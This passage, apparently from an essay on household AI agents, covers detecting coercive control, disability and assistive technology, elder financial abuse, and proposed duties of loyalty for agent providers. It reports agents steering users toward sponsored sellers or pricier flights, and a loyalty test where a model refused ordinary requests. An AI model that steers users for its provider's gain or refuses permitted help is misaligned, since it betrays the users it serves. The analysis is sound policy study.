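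Chang and colleagues treat refusing the letter as the best response, which is open to question. An abused woman may know that an apology will keep her safe that night. An attorney in Freed and colleagues' study described a client who put up with harassment because she thought reporting it would put her in more danger. Chang and colleagues reply that their standard also rewards a model for affirming the woman's right to decide, but they didn't formally consult survivors. A safer response might first help her think about her safety, then let her decide about the letter.

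Ben's agent would face a harder task than the models in this study. The woman in the scenario was the user, and she described the control openly. Ben gives his agent its instructions, and it would have to infer abuse from payments, settings and messages that may look the same in a happy marriage.

Even a fairly accurate detector would make many false accusations, because most homes are not abusive. Suppose coercive control occurs in 2% of a million homes. A sensitive detector finds 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other homes, while a less sensitive one finds half of the cases and wrongly flags 1%.

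| | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive homes it flags | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Abusive homes it misses | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Other homes it flags | 49,000 | 9,800 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 25% | 51% |

The percentages are invented, but the trade-off is real. The cautious detector accuses far fewer innocent people, and it misses 6,000 more victims.

An agent that misses coercive control can add to the harm. Brodie writes that survivors become more isolated when professionals dismiss their concerns. If Ana asks the agent whether Ben's behaviour is normal and it reassures her, she may stop asking anyone.

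An abuser could also use the detector against the victim. jessmaeve's partner wanted a machine to confirm that she was the manipulative one, and he called her silence abuse. An agent that had read only his account might have agreed with him.

Retaliation is the most serious danger. If Ben can read the agent's log, he could learn from a warning to Ana that she may be looking for help or that the agent suspects him. He could punish her for it even if she had said nothing. Reporting him to the police without her agreement could be worse, since she might still be living with him after the police left. Providers' current rules against reporting by their models make sense here.

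It therefore seems better for the agent to judge particular requests than to judge the relationship. It could refuse to monitor another adult in secret, whoever asks and whatever the reason. It wouldn't have to decide whether Ben is an abuser, and refusing him wouldn't imply that he is one, because everyone would get the same refusal. The rule would also block some harmless requests, such as Ben secretly checking when Ana will be out so that he can prepare a surprise party. It wouldn't prevent control that Ben exercises openly.

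If Ana herself asks for help, the agent should answer her, explain who might see the conversation and point her to people who can help her plan. This depends on her having an account that Ben can't open.

### Whether a provider can coercively control a user

A provider also monitors its users, sets rules for them and can threaten to cut them off. One way to consider whether that could also amount to coercive control is to compare the two relationships on each element of Section 76.

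| Element | Ben's treatment of Ana, if he abuses the agent | The provider's treatment of Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or continuous | Yes, if he keeps the restrictions in place | Often, since it collects data and applies its rules every day |
| Controlling or coercive | Yes, if he monitors, restricts or threatens her | Arguable in some cases, such as a threat to suspend him unless he gives it wider access |
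| Personally connected | Yes, they are married | No |
| Serious effect | Yes, if she fears violence or suffers serious distress that disrupts her life | Possible if he loses access to his money, but he is unlikely to fear violence |
| Knows or ought to know | Probably, because he lives with her | Unclear, because it may have the evidence without anyone having looked at it |

A company can't meet the legal requirement of a personal connection. English law generally counts a company as a person, but it can't be Ben's wife, former partner or cousin. Most of the other elements could be met in an extreme case. The father in San Francisco who lost his Google account may well have suffered serious distress, but it came from one decision and its consequences, and there is no sign that anyone at Google wanted to run his life.

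One could reply that the list of relationships is only a choice by Parliament, which has already changed it once. Organisations can control individuals in the way Stark described. An employer who keeps a live-in worker's passport, monitors her calls and threatens to have her deported has taken away much of her freedom. English law can treat such cases as modern slavery, so it doesn't need to extend the law on families to cover them.

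A better reason to keep the concepts apart is that an abusive partner adapts his rules to one woman, using what he knows about her fears, her friends and her children, while a provider applies much the same rules to millions of people and usually wants their money or data. A household agent could narrow this difference, because the provider's software may come to know Ben's fears well. If a company used that knowledge to frighten him out of leaving, its conduct would be much closer to an abuser's. No known case of this involves a household agent.

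For existing providers, "leverage" and "domination" are more accurate terms. They describe a company that can raise Ben's price or suspend him at will, without implying that he lives in fear of it. They also point to different remedies, since Ben needs a rival provider, a right of appeal and a way to take his data with him, whereas a woman whose husband controls her may need a refuge, a court order and a phone he doesn't know about.

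A provider can still give an abuser much of his power without controlling anyone itself. One survivor in New York had a phone that her husband had bought and registered in his name. When she called the phone company to have his access removed, it refused because the account was his. The company was following a rule that protects most customers from fraud. Ana would face the same rule if she asked the agent's provider to end Ben's control of the front-door lock.

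## Assistive technology and care

Advice to depend less on an agent does little for someone who can't read her post or get out of bed without help. Disabled people have faced this problem for decades, and many responded by redefining independence. The independent living movement developed in the United States around 1970 in opposition to institutions, where staff decided when residents ate, washed and went out. The Independent Living Institute, a Swedish organisation, quotes a British definition in which independence is "not necessarily about doing things for yourself" but about control over daily life.

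By this definition, a woman who needs two hours of help every morning but chooses the helper and the time is more independent than a man who can dress himself but has to do it when the staff say so. Independence depends less on how much help someone needs than on who gives the instructions. Ana's mother needs the agent's reminders to take her tablets. The movement would object less to that need than to Ben choosing the agent and setting the times.

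Emerson's account of dependence still applies. Someone can direct every detail of the help she receives and lose all of it overnight if the helper resigns or the company closes.

### Disabled employers and their assistants

The movement's solution was the personal assistant, whom the disabled person recruits, trains and manages. In Britain, councils can give people money instead of care services, and an estimated 70,000 people employ their own staff. *Trouble in Direct Payment Personal Assistance Relationships* (Porter, Shakespeare and Stockl, 2021) draws on interviews with 30 employers, three of them parents of disabled children, and 28 assistants. Everyone interviewed had run into trouble at some point. The relationships were still flexible and empowering most of the time, according to Medical Xpress' *Personal assistance relationships are complex and need support, study finds* (2017).

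Employers could hire and dismiss their assistants, but the assistants had power too. One man offered his assistant a choice of *Fifty Shades of Grey* or *Birdman* at the cinema. She refused to watch *Fifty Shades*, he gave way, and for days he wondered whether he should let her decide what he saw. Another employer had to call the police about an assistant who stole from her and her children.

The employers' freedom also put a strain on their assistants. One agreed to work one 12-hour shift in a week but worked four because she felt responsible for her employer. Graby (2018) objects more generally that disabled people's autonomy arguably disadvantages assistants as workers. This objection largely doesn't apply to a household agent, at least if it has no interests of its own. Ana's mother could ask it to read the same letter aloud at three in the morning without tiring anyone.

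Employers found it harder to give orders to assistants they were close to. In *Metaphors to work by* (Shakespeare, Stockl and Porter), people described assistants as "paid friends", "staff" or "quasi-family". In *Performance management* (Porter, Shakespeare and Stockl, 2019), several employers felt awkward about correcting an assistant they liked, and one preferred to hire strangers for that reason. Assistants learned almost everything about their employers and often shared little about themselves. One said of his employer, "her life is my life, I don't want my life to be hers". An AI agent widens this gap in knowledge, since it may store everything it reads while its user learns very little about the company that provides it.

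One employer hired four or five assistants because he found it a strain to spend all week with the same person. This presumably also meant that no single assistant could leave him stranded. Another employer dismissed an assistant who objected on religious grounds to driving him to visit sex workers and called him a pervert. If an AI agent refuses a lawful request because of its provider's rules, a disabled user has to find a provider with different rules, because another copy of the agent would follow the same ones.

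Some assistants also answered to someone other than the person they assisted. One worked for a young man whose mother rang at lunchtime to check how the assistant had arranged the food on the plate. The assistant thought the son could manage more than she allowed, but decided it wasn't his place to say so. Ben is in the same position as the young man's mother, because his agent will follow his settings even if Ana's mother wants something different. The agent may be unable to take her side.

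The researchers excluded people with intellectual disabilities, so their findings are a less reliable guide to people who struggle to give instructions at all.

### Why people give devices up

People who dislike a device can put it in a cupboard. In 1993, Phillips and Zhao surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities and found that they had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. They gave up mobility aids more often than other kinds, and were likeliest to give a device up in the first year or after five years. Four things went with abandonment:

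- nobody had taken the user's opinion into account when choosing the device
- the device was easy to get
- it worked badly
- the user's needs changed

Devices that are easy to get are more likely to be abandoned, probably because they may be supplied without anyone checking that they suit the person.

Later figures for abandonment are similar on average but vary a lot. *The use of evidence-based guidance to enable reliable and accurate measurements* puts the commonly reported rate at about 30% one year after delivery. *From abandonment to adoption*, a 2026 review of technology for people who are blind or have low vision, cites 17% after three months for aids such as magnifiers from one clinic, and up to 78% for hearing aids. The review also counts people who replaced a device with a different type as having abandoned it, so some of them may have found something better.

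Whether people had a say is a recurring theme in newer research. *Usability, occupational performance and satisfaction evaluation of a smart environment* (2021) studied a system that let people with severe motor disabilities control their homes with their eyes. It recommends involving them in the choice, and cites earlier work in which patients' non-acceptance made up 30.3% of the reasons for abandoning or not using a device. Some people saw the device as proof that they had lost their independence. *Minor Resistance* (2025) describes related research on how stigma affects whether people use a device in front of others.

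This doesn't prove that consultation keeps devices in use, because clinics that ask patients what they want may also fit devices better and help when a device breaks. But consultation costs little, and the movement would want it even if it didn't lower abandonment rates.

Ben installed the agent in one evening and nobody asked Ana's mother about it, so it had two of Phillips and Zhao's four warning signs from the first day. She can't put it away in a cupboard, because it runs on Ben's phone. She can only ignore its reminders, which Ben may take as a sign that her memory is getting worse.

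There is still little research on how disabled and older people use AI. *From abandonment to adoption* cites a finding that 87% of people who are blind or have low vision are interested in AI assistants, but there is little evidence on how many keep using digital tools. In *Employment-Related Assistive Technology Needs in Autistic Adults* (2025), one participant used a smartwatch for reminders, Alexa for hands-free tasks and ChatGPT for quick information and support. Others had stopped using a technology because it was uncomfortable or hard to use, or because an update had made it less accessible. An unannounced update can change an assistant so much that someone who relies on a fixed routine effectively has to get used to a new one.

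Berlinger et al. (2026), in *Building a companion*, examine guidance written by and for a robotics team developing a companion robot for older people who live alone. They note that there are no long-term data yet on older adults' use of AI tools. So nobody can say whether an agent would help Ana's mother manage her own affairs for longer or make her give them up sooner.

### When the maker gives up on its users

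Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, an implant for people with an inherited disease that destroys the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses sent video to a small processor, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 points. Electrodes on the retina then produced patches of light and dark. More than 350 people received the implant. Terry Byland, who had an implant in each eye, said it helped him stay inside the stripes of a pedestrian crossing.

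In July 2019, the company told users that it would stop making the implant but would continue to provide support and supplies, according to Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022). In March 2020, it ran out of money and laid off most of its staff without telling users. Ross Doerr, a user who had recently learned that he was eligible for an upgrade, heard the news when he called his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job. He said that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise". The company paused all technical support that year, according to *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (2026).

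Users also lost access to the people who understood the device. When Doerr's doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, he couldn't find out whether an MRI scan was safe with the implant. His dentist was afraid to take an X-ray.

Second Sight did very little to repair the damage. It had a limited stock of spare glasses and processors, but as far as the reporters could tell, most users learned about the spares only after the reporters started investigating. One user crowdsourced a replacement unit, according to Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds*. Nobody can repair the part inside the eye, so if it fails, surgeons can only remove it or leave it there.

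In 2013, Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when her Second Sight implant beeped and shut down for good. This is the best-known story about the implant, and people often tell it as part of the company's collapse. That is slightly misleading, because Second Sight was still in business at the time, and even a working company can't guarantee that a device will last.

The technology has since passed through several owners. *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026) reports that the current one, Cortigent, is planning another merger to raise $10 million to $15 million for a brain implant, and that its auditors doubt it can stay in business. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, quoted in BioEdge's *‘Beep, beep, beep’* (2026), points out that a bankrupt company can't honour a duty of support. He concludes that patients' consent should cover the economic risk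 and who controls the device.

Embodied's Moxie was an $800 robot for children aged 5 to 10, and many families bought it for children who found social life difficult. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) explains that everything Moxie did required a constant connection to the company's AI. In December 2024, after a funder pulled out, Embodied announced that it was closing. It offered no refunds, except perhaps for orders from the previous 30 days, according to Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid’s Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026) quotes a parent who hoped the company would at least give families a couple of days to say goodbye.

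Embodied did more for its customers than Second Sight had. It sent parents a letter to help them explain the closure and released OpenMoxie, free software that lets families run the robot from their own computers. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install a final update before the servers closed, by 30 January 2025 at the latest, and then set up the software themselves. The company offered no warranty or customer support and directed people with questions to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video.

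*I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls this damage control because it came late and required technical skill. That seems a little harsh, since a robot that some families can revive is better than one that nobody can, but parents did have to do the work. *Rip Moxie* (Jonas, Tanaka and Su, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the company's messages and users' reactions online, and adds that parents also had to do the explaining and handle the grief.

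Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children and asked who was responsible. Participants named the company most often, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue. The video probably made them more sympathetic to the children than a written description would have. One practical suggestion was to make basic functions work without the company's servers.

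A household agent's tablet reminders could easily work that way. But the provider would have to build this in while it was still doing well, because a company that is closing down has few engineers left.

### Who decides when someone needs help deciding

A person can also lose control over her help when the law gives that control to someone else. Under guardianship, a court decides that she can't manage some or all of her affairs and appoints another person to decide for her. With a power of attorney, she chooses that person herself while she is still able to. In supported decision-making, other people help her make and carry out her own decisions, for example by explaining a contract in simpler words or going with her to the bank.

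Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) is the main legal basis for supported decision-making. It gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, so the law must recognise their decisions as binding. Countries must provide the support people need to use this capacity. They must also provide safeguards to ensure that the arrangements respect the person's will and preferences, last no longer than necessary, and are free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. The Independent Living Institute interprets the convention in the movement's terms, as protecting the freedom to choose and control.

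The disagreement is over what happens when support isn't enough. In 2014, the UN committee that oversees the convention said that countries must abolish systems in which one person decides for another. It said that if nobody can find out what someone wants, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences instead of her best interests. But Australia had declared when it ratified the convention that it understood Article 12 to allow substitute decisions as a last resort.

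Critics of the committee argue that a person with advanced dementia may have no clear wishes about her pension, so her "supporter" really makes the decision, perhaps with fewer checks than a guardian would face. The objection is serious, but asking what she would want can still lead to a different decision from asking what would be good for her. If Ana's mother gave $200 to a donkey sanctuary every Christmas for 30 years, a supporter following her known preferences would continue the donations, even though saving the money might be better for her.

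English law takes a middle course. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves, and requires others to try all practicable ways of helping them before concluding that they can't. An unwise decision isn't enough to show incapacity. To make a particular decision, a person must be able to:

1. understand the relevant information
2. retain it
3. use or weigh it
4. communicate a choice

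She needs to retain the information only long enough to decide. If she can't do one of these things because of a condition such as dementia, others may decide in her best interests, but they must consider her past and present wishes.

### What the agent may do for Ana's mother

Suppose Ana's mother has two offers for her phone contract. She understands them but forgets the first while hearing about the second. The agent can repeat both, put them side by side in large print and record what she chose and why. With this help, she may be able to make a decision that others would have made for her.

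The agent should then carry out her choice, even if Ben thinks the other contract is better. At present it would ask Ben for approval first. Unless she has an account of her own, or at least instructions he can't override, Ben is still making the decision, although she is present. The experiments on steering also show how an agent could influence her through its recommendations. An agent whose provider earned more from one of the contracts would have the kind of conflict of interest that Article 12 is meant to exclude.

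The agent has a harder decision when her wishes change. On Monday she asks it to send her grandson $2,000 for a car. On Tuesday she has forgotten and the idea alarms her, and on Thursday she asks again. This doesn't prove that she can't decide, since people without memory problems also change their minds about helping relatives with money. The agent shouldn't simply follow whichever answer Ben prefers.

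A sensible rule would depend on how easily she could undo the result. If she wants a taxi or a different film, the agent can act at once. For a large payment, it could wait two days, then ask her again at a time when she is usually alert and remind her of the reasons she gave for and against it. She should set up this delay herself while she can, as Pettit's Andrea did with the key to her drinks cupboard. The agent should ask only once more, because asking until she said no would wear her down.

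The same goes for her tablets. If she refuses one, the agent can tell her what it is for. It can also tell Ana about the refusal, if her mother has agreed to that. It shouldn't turn off the television to make her take the tablet.

Someone who uses an AI agent to help manage her money may eventually be unable to manage it even with help. In England, an ordinary power of attorney ends at this point, but a lasting power of attorney continues if she made one while she still had mental capacity. The attorney has to be a person or, for financial matters, possibly a trust company, so she can't appoint the AI agent.

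If she appointed Ana, Ana now has legal authority over her mother's money, but Ben still controls the software that spends it. Setting up the agent does not by itself give him authority over his mother-in-law's account. If nobody holds a lasting power of attorney, someone may have to apply to a court. The danger is that nobody notices, because an agent that still has the login will keep paying the bills as before.

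The agent may also have years of her messages and could use them to guess what she would have wanted. Philosophers disagree about how much her earlier wishes should count. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the values a person held when competent should still govern her care after she develops dementia. Rebecca Dresser replied that this could put the interests of a past self the person no longer remembers ahead of her interests now.

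If Ana's mother was a vegetarian for 40 years and now asks for a ham sandwich, Dworkin's argument gives Ana a reason to refuse, and Dresser's gives her a reason to make it. Dresser seems right about the sandwich, because the pleasure is immediate and Ana's mother may still be able to choose what she eats. Her earlier values deserve more weight in decisions she can no longer understand, such as whether to sell her house. In either case, the agent's guess about her mother's wishes is only evidence for Ana to consider, particularly if it is based on messages from ten years ago.

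### Who takes older people's money

The usual argument for letting an agent or a relative watch over an older person's account is that it prevents theft. AARP, an American organisation for older people, estimated in 2023 that Americans over 60 lose $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation, and that people the victims knew, such as relatives, friends and carers, took $20.3 billion of this, or 72%.

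By contrast, about 80% of the bank reports of suspected elder exploitation analysed by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, concerned scams, mostly by strangers. The analysis covered about 155,000 reports from the year to June 2023, involving some $27 billion. That amount can include attempted payments, so it isn't a measure of losses. People over 60 reported losing $4.9 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI.

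These figures don't necessarily conflict. A bank can spot a sudden transfer abroad much more easily than a son's use of his mother's card for his own groceries, and many parents would never report their son. AARP's figure includes an estimate of such unreported losses, which also makes it much more uncertain.

If this estimate is roughly right, an agent that only looks for suspicious strangers would miss most of the losses. If every victim had an agent that prevented 90% of losses to strangers, this would save $7.2 billion, about a quarter of the total. But if giving relatives control of these agents led to 36% more theft by people the victims knew, the savings would disappear.

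If every alert about his mother-in-law's money goes to Ben, the alerts can help protect her from other people but not from him, though he may be perfectly honest. Economic abuse by a partner raises the same difficulty, and Ben's mother-in-law may be less able than Ana to notice a missing payment. It would help if the agent also sent her statements to someone she chose from outside the home who couldn't move the money.

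### Protection and the right to take risks

The State of Minnesota's *The Independent Living Movement* describes self-determination as including "being allowed to fail." Robert Perske called this the "dignity of risk" in 1972, arguing that people with intellectual disabilities suffer when others shield them from every ordinary danger. Porter and colleagues value personal assistance partly because it lets disabled people take risks that others take for granted.

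One assistant in their study had come from a care home and was upset to find that her new employer kept bleach under the sink, not in a locked cupboard. Care homes have good reasons to lock up bleach, but her new employer lived in a private house. A provider that designs its agent for the most vulnerable user it can imagine will make the same mistake in millions of homes. It might block all payments to betting sites by users over 75.

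The case for protection is also strong. Someone who loses her savings at 80 can't earn them back, and her family may have to support her. Respect for her choices is a poor reason to let a fraud go ahead. If a caller pretends to be her grandson and asks for $5,000, she is trying to help her grandson, so holding the payment until someone calls his usual number serves her purpose.

A new friend who keeps borrowing money is a harder case. He may be exploiting her, or she may know he won't pay it back and think his company is worth it. The agent could tell her how much she has lent him, which she may have forgotten, and ask whether she wants to talk to someone about it. It shouldn't report him to Ben behind her back.

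A $50 bet on a horse is much simpler. If she knows she may lose the money and can still pay for her food, the agent should place the bet.

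## Legal duties: loyalty and liability for losses

The agent has to choose a bookmaker for Ana's mother's $50 bet. Bookmakers often pay websites that send them new customers, so the agent's provider could earn more if the agent picked one that offers her worse odds. Whether this is legal depends on whether the provider owes a duty of loyalty to the people its agent serves. If the agent stakes $500 by mistake, different laws determine who bears the loss.

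### What a human agent owes

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal. The agent is a fiduciary, which means they must put the principal's interests ahead of their own. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000. The agent can't bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. Because of this duty of loyalty, the principal doesn't have to forbid every such trick in advance. An agent who had permission to spend $100 on a delivery but spent $150 may also have to pay the extra $50 themselves.

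An AI agent has no money to repay losses, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450, and buys it at the higher price because its provider has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. When an AI agent does it, the customer may never learn of the $425 offer, and it is unclear whether anyone owed him a duty.

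### The case for a statute

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI published in August, argue that Congress should create the duty. Their argument has six steps:

1. Providers have commercial interests that can conflict with their users' interests. Amazon's shopping agent can buy from other companies' websites, but Amazon gains if customers stay in its app and choose its advertising partners.
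2. Users can't see these conflicts. Amazon doesn't tell them how its agent weighs its own products against others, and people may never see the options an agent rejected.
3. Disclosure isn't enough. It helps only people who have the time and skill to judge what they read, and who have somewhere else to go.
4. Agency law doesn't supply the duty by itself. It treats software as the user's instrument, so the software can't be an agent in the legal sense. The company probably isn't one either, because the user doesn't directly control what it does.
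5. Existing regulation leaves a gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has punished companies for exaggerating what their AI can do, but not for hidden steering.
6. Legislation should therefore impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that build and run agents.

The third step has good experimental support, since "Sponsored" labels barely reduced a persuasive chatbot's influence on what people bought. The fifth is weaker. Genasci Smith and colleagues themselves note that the FTC could treat hidden steering as an unfair practice, and that its endorsement guidelines already call for companies to disclose commercial ties. Some law therefore already applies to providers, though a statute would make the duty clearer and easier to enforce.

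Under the proposal, companies would have four obligations:

- They must disclose referral fees and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
- They must not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
- They may use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
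- They must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The model for this duty is a 1974 American pension law, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A provider would owe Ben loyalty while its agent was booking his flight, but not when setting his subscription price. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where many professionals already have such duties.

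The obligation on data has the same weakness that the brief identifies in disclosure. If Ben doesn't have the time or skill to judge a notice about commissions, he is no better at judging a request to use his messages for advertising, and he will probably press "agree".

A ban on conflicts of interest would also miss some of the steering that researchers have found. For example, models recommended more expensive flights to richer users even though nobody was paying a commission. To cover such cases, the law would also need a duty of care, which requires competence as well as honesty.

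### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a draft bill in June 2026 that contains both duties. He introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act. The bill would open large online platforms to users' agents and regulate the agents that gain access.

Any platform with more than 50 million American customers would have to let a user's registered agent do what the user can do there. Amazon could no longer block Muse just because it prefers its own agent. It could still set reasonable security standards and charge fees in proportion to its costs. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents would use a separate interface built for them, instead of operating a browser as if they were the user.

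The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), prohibits an agent from managing a user's purchases or accounts in a way that:

- benefits the agent to the user's detriment
- causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm
- goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

The agent must also show the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user can see. It may not use the user's data for advertising, profiling or sale. Users can't waive any of these duties, even by consent, which makes the draft stricter than the Stanford proposal. The draft would also cover the more expensive flights, because a user who asked for the cheapest ticket and got a much more expensive one could say that the agent had ignored her directions, whether or not anyone earned a commission.

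Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could revoke their registration. In setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. This matters because each user's loss is often small. If an agent overcharged a million people by $25 each, hardly any would sue, but the FTC could fine the provider for a million violations. A single bad booking might go unpunished, however, because the draft holds the provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations.

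The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and no further action has been reported. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The Democrats take control of Congress that month and are preparing bills on AI testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Some Republicans are interested too. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley used a hearing on 30 September to propose making technology firms liable for attacks by their agents. His proposal concerns attacks rather than everyday losses such as an overpriced hotel room, and it put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

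### Can a company serve its users and its shareholders?

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main doubt about such duties in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" in 2019. They were responding to Jack Balkin's proposal that companies like Facebook and Google should owe their users the kind of loyalty that doctors owe patients. Khan and Pozen pointed out that under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If a company earns its revenue by selling advertisers access to its users, its directors can't put both users and shareholders first. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would make such companies look trustworthy and distract from stronger remedies, such as breaking them up or changing how they make money.

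Balkin replied that directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a new statutory duty would become one of the legal limits on that pursuit. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly point to healthcare and finance, where duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them.

This answers the legal half of the objection. No shareholder could successfully sue Meta's directors for obeying the AI AGENT Act. But a company that earns a fee on every sale still has the same incentive, and will read words like "materially undermine" as loosely as its lawyers allow. A duty of loyalty will therefore probably work best if it also changes how providers earn their money. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's data rules to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. A provider paid a flat fee would gain nothing by sending Ana's mother to the worse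 bookmaker.

### Proving that an agent was disloyal

Booking a more expensive hotel doesn't prove that the agent was disloyal, because it may have chosen the hotel for its quiet rooms. Ben would have to show that the commission changed the agent's choice, and he can't see what it would have chosen without one. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, because users can't see breaches and each user usually loses little.

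A regulator could do better by repeating the steering experiments. It could send an agent the same thousand requests with and without a commission on offer and compare the agent's choices. This would show disloyalty across many bookings even if nobody could prove it in any single booking.

Warner's draft requires an agent to record the "actions taken on the user's behalf", which may not include the options it rejected. A record could show Ben that the agent booked a room for $450 without showing him that it rejected one for $425. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, such as unauthorised actions and financial damage. These reports would reveal expensive mistakes, but a company is unlikely to report steering that it regards as good salesmanship.

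### Loyal to whom?

In a shared home, loyalty to the user can make things worse for the other people who live there. Warner's draft protects the person who authorised the agent, and in Ana's home that is Ben. If he asks for a list of the evenings she came home late, a loyal agent should comply. The draft prohibits foreseeable harm "to the user", so it doesn't cover harm to Ana. It also lets the user have records deleted, so Ben could remove the evidence of what his agent did with their joint account.

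At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, asked who counts as the consumer when an agent makes an unauthorised payment, and to whom an investment adviser would owe fiduciary duties (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

Older law on loyalty has some answers. A lawyer generally can't represent both spouses in a divorce, and may not help a client commit fraud, even out of loyalty. A trustee who manages money for several people must treat them impartially. An agent connected to a joint account could likewise owe loyalty to both account holders, so that it couldn't hide a payment from Ana on Ben's orders.

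This would work for the account because the bank's records show who owns it. No similar record lists who is entitled to use the heating or the family calendar. For these, it would be simpler to limit what any user may ask of an agent, as the law limits what clients may ask of their lawyers, than to make the agent loyal to several members of a household who disagree.

### A test with 47 scenarios

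Providers could also promise loyalty voluntarily, but few seem eager to. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None accepted a duty of loyalty, and all left the user with much of the risk of relying on the product. Paying for a better plan generally didn't change this.

Software companies that serve law firms often accept a limited role as the firm's confidential agent. Law firms insist on this because a lawyer who sent client documents to an ordinary outside company might lose the right to keep them secret in court. Greenwood takes the arrangement as evidence that the consumer terms are a market choice. He proposes that providers promise specific behaviour that outsiders can check, such as never letting a commission influence a recommendation without disclosing it.

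To show how such checks could work, he wrote a test for Loyal Agents, a project that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs with the Consumer Reports Innovation Lab. The test has 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses. The model being tested receives a summary of its duties and a list of what the user allows, such as purchases of up to $200 from Apple or Amazon. Fixed rules check each answer for particular behaviour, and a second AI model judges whether the first acted as a loyal agent should.

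Greenwood tried the test on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

| What the test checked | Passed |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, consumer scenarios | 33 of 40 |
| Overall judgement, business scenarios | 7 of 7 |
| Offered a chance to confirm or correct | 47 of 47 |
| Kept commissions from influencing its advice | 3 of 3 |

All seven failures were refusals. When the user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that it could only carry out transactions with specific sellers, and it refused to recommend a restaurant for much the same reason. It treated a limit on its spending as a limit on what help it could give. A human assistant who did this would be loyal in a sense, but too unhelpful to keep.

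One of the failures is debatable. The model declined to produce a credit report on a man called John Doe for the user to give to a bank. The test counts this as a failure on the grounds that a loyal agent should have prepared the report carefully, but many people would want an agent to ask first whether John Doe had agreed.

The result on commissions is the most relevant to loyalty, but it is also the least informative because only three scenarios contained a conflict of interest. A model influenced by commissions half the time would still pass all three in one run out of eight. An earlier version of the test obscured the small sample by awarding a pass to any scenario in which it found no commission. Greenwood now reports those scenarios as not applicable.

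The test also measures only what a model writes, not how it spends money. The model had just read its duties, and nobody tried to persuade it to abandon them over a long conversation. The experiments on sponsored flights gave models the opposite kind of instruction, and most models followed it. Together the results suggest that a model's loyalty depends heavily on its provider's instructions, which is a good reason to place the legal duty on the provider.

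### When $90 becomes $900

An agent can be loyal and still misread a bill. Suppose a plumber charges $90, and Ben's agent, which has his bank login, sends $900. Ben is entitled to ask for the other $810 back, but the plumber has stopped answering his phone.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the rules that carry it out, known as Regulation E, cover electronic payments from a consumer's bank account. They protect people well against theft. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out how much a customer can lose after someone steals a bank card:

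| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first theft | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for the earlier transfers, plus all later ones that a report in time would have prevented |

The order of the thefts also affects how much the customer can lose. Say a customer learns on Monday that a thief has his card, and tells the bank on Friday. If the thief took $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the customer can lose $500, with $50 from the first theft and $450 from the second. If the thief took the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, the customer can lose only $150, because the law caps his loss from the first two business days at $50. The bank can't charge the customer more for being careless, even if he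 wrote his PIN on the card.

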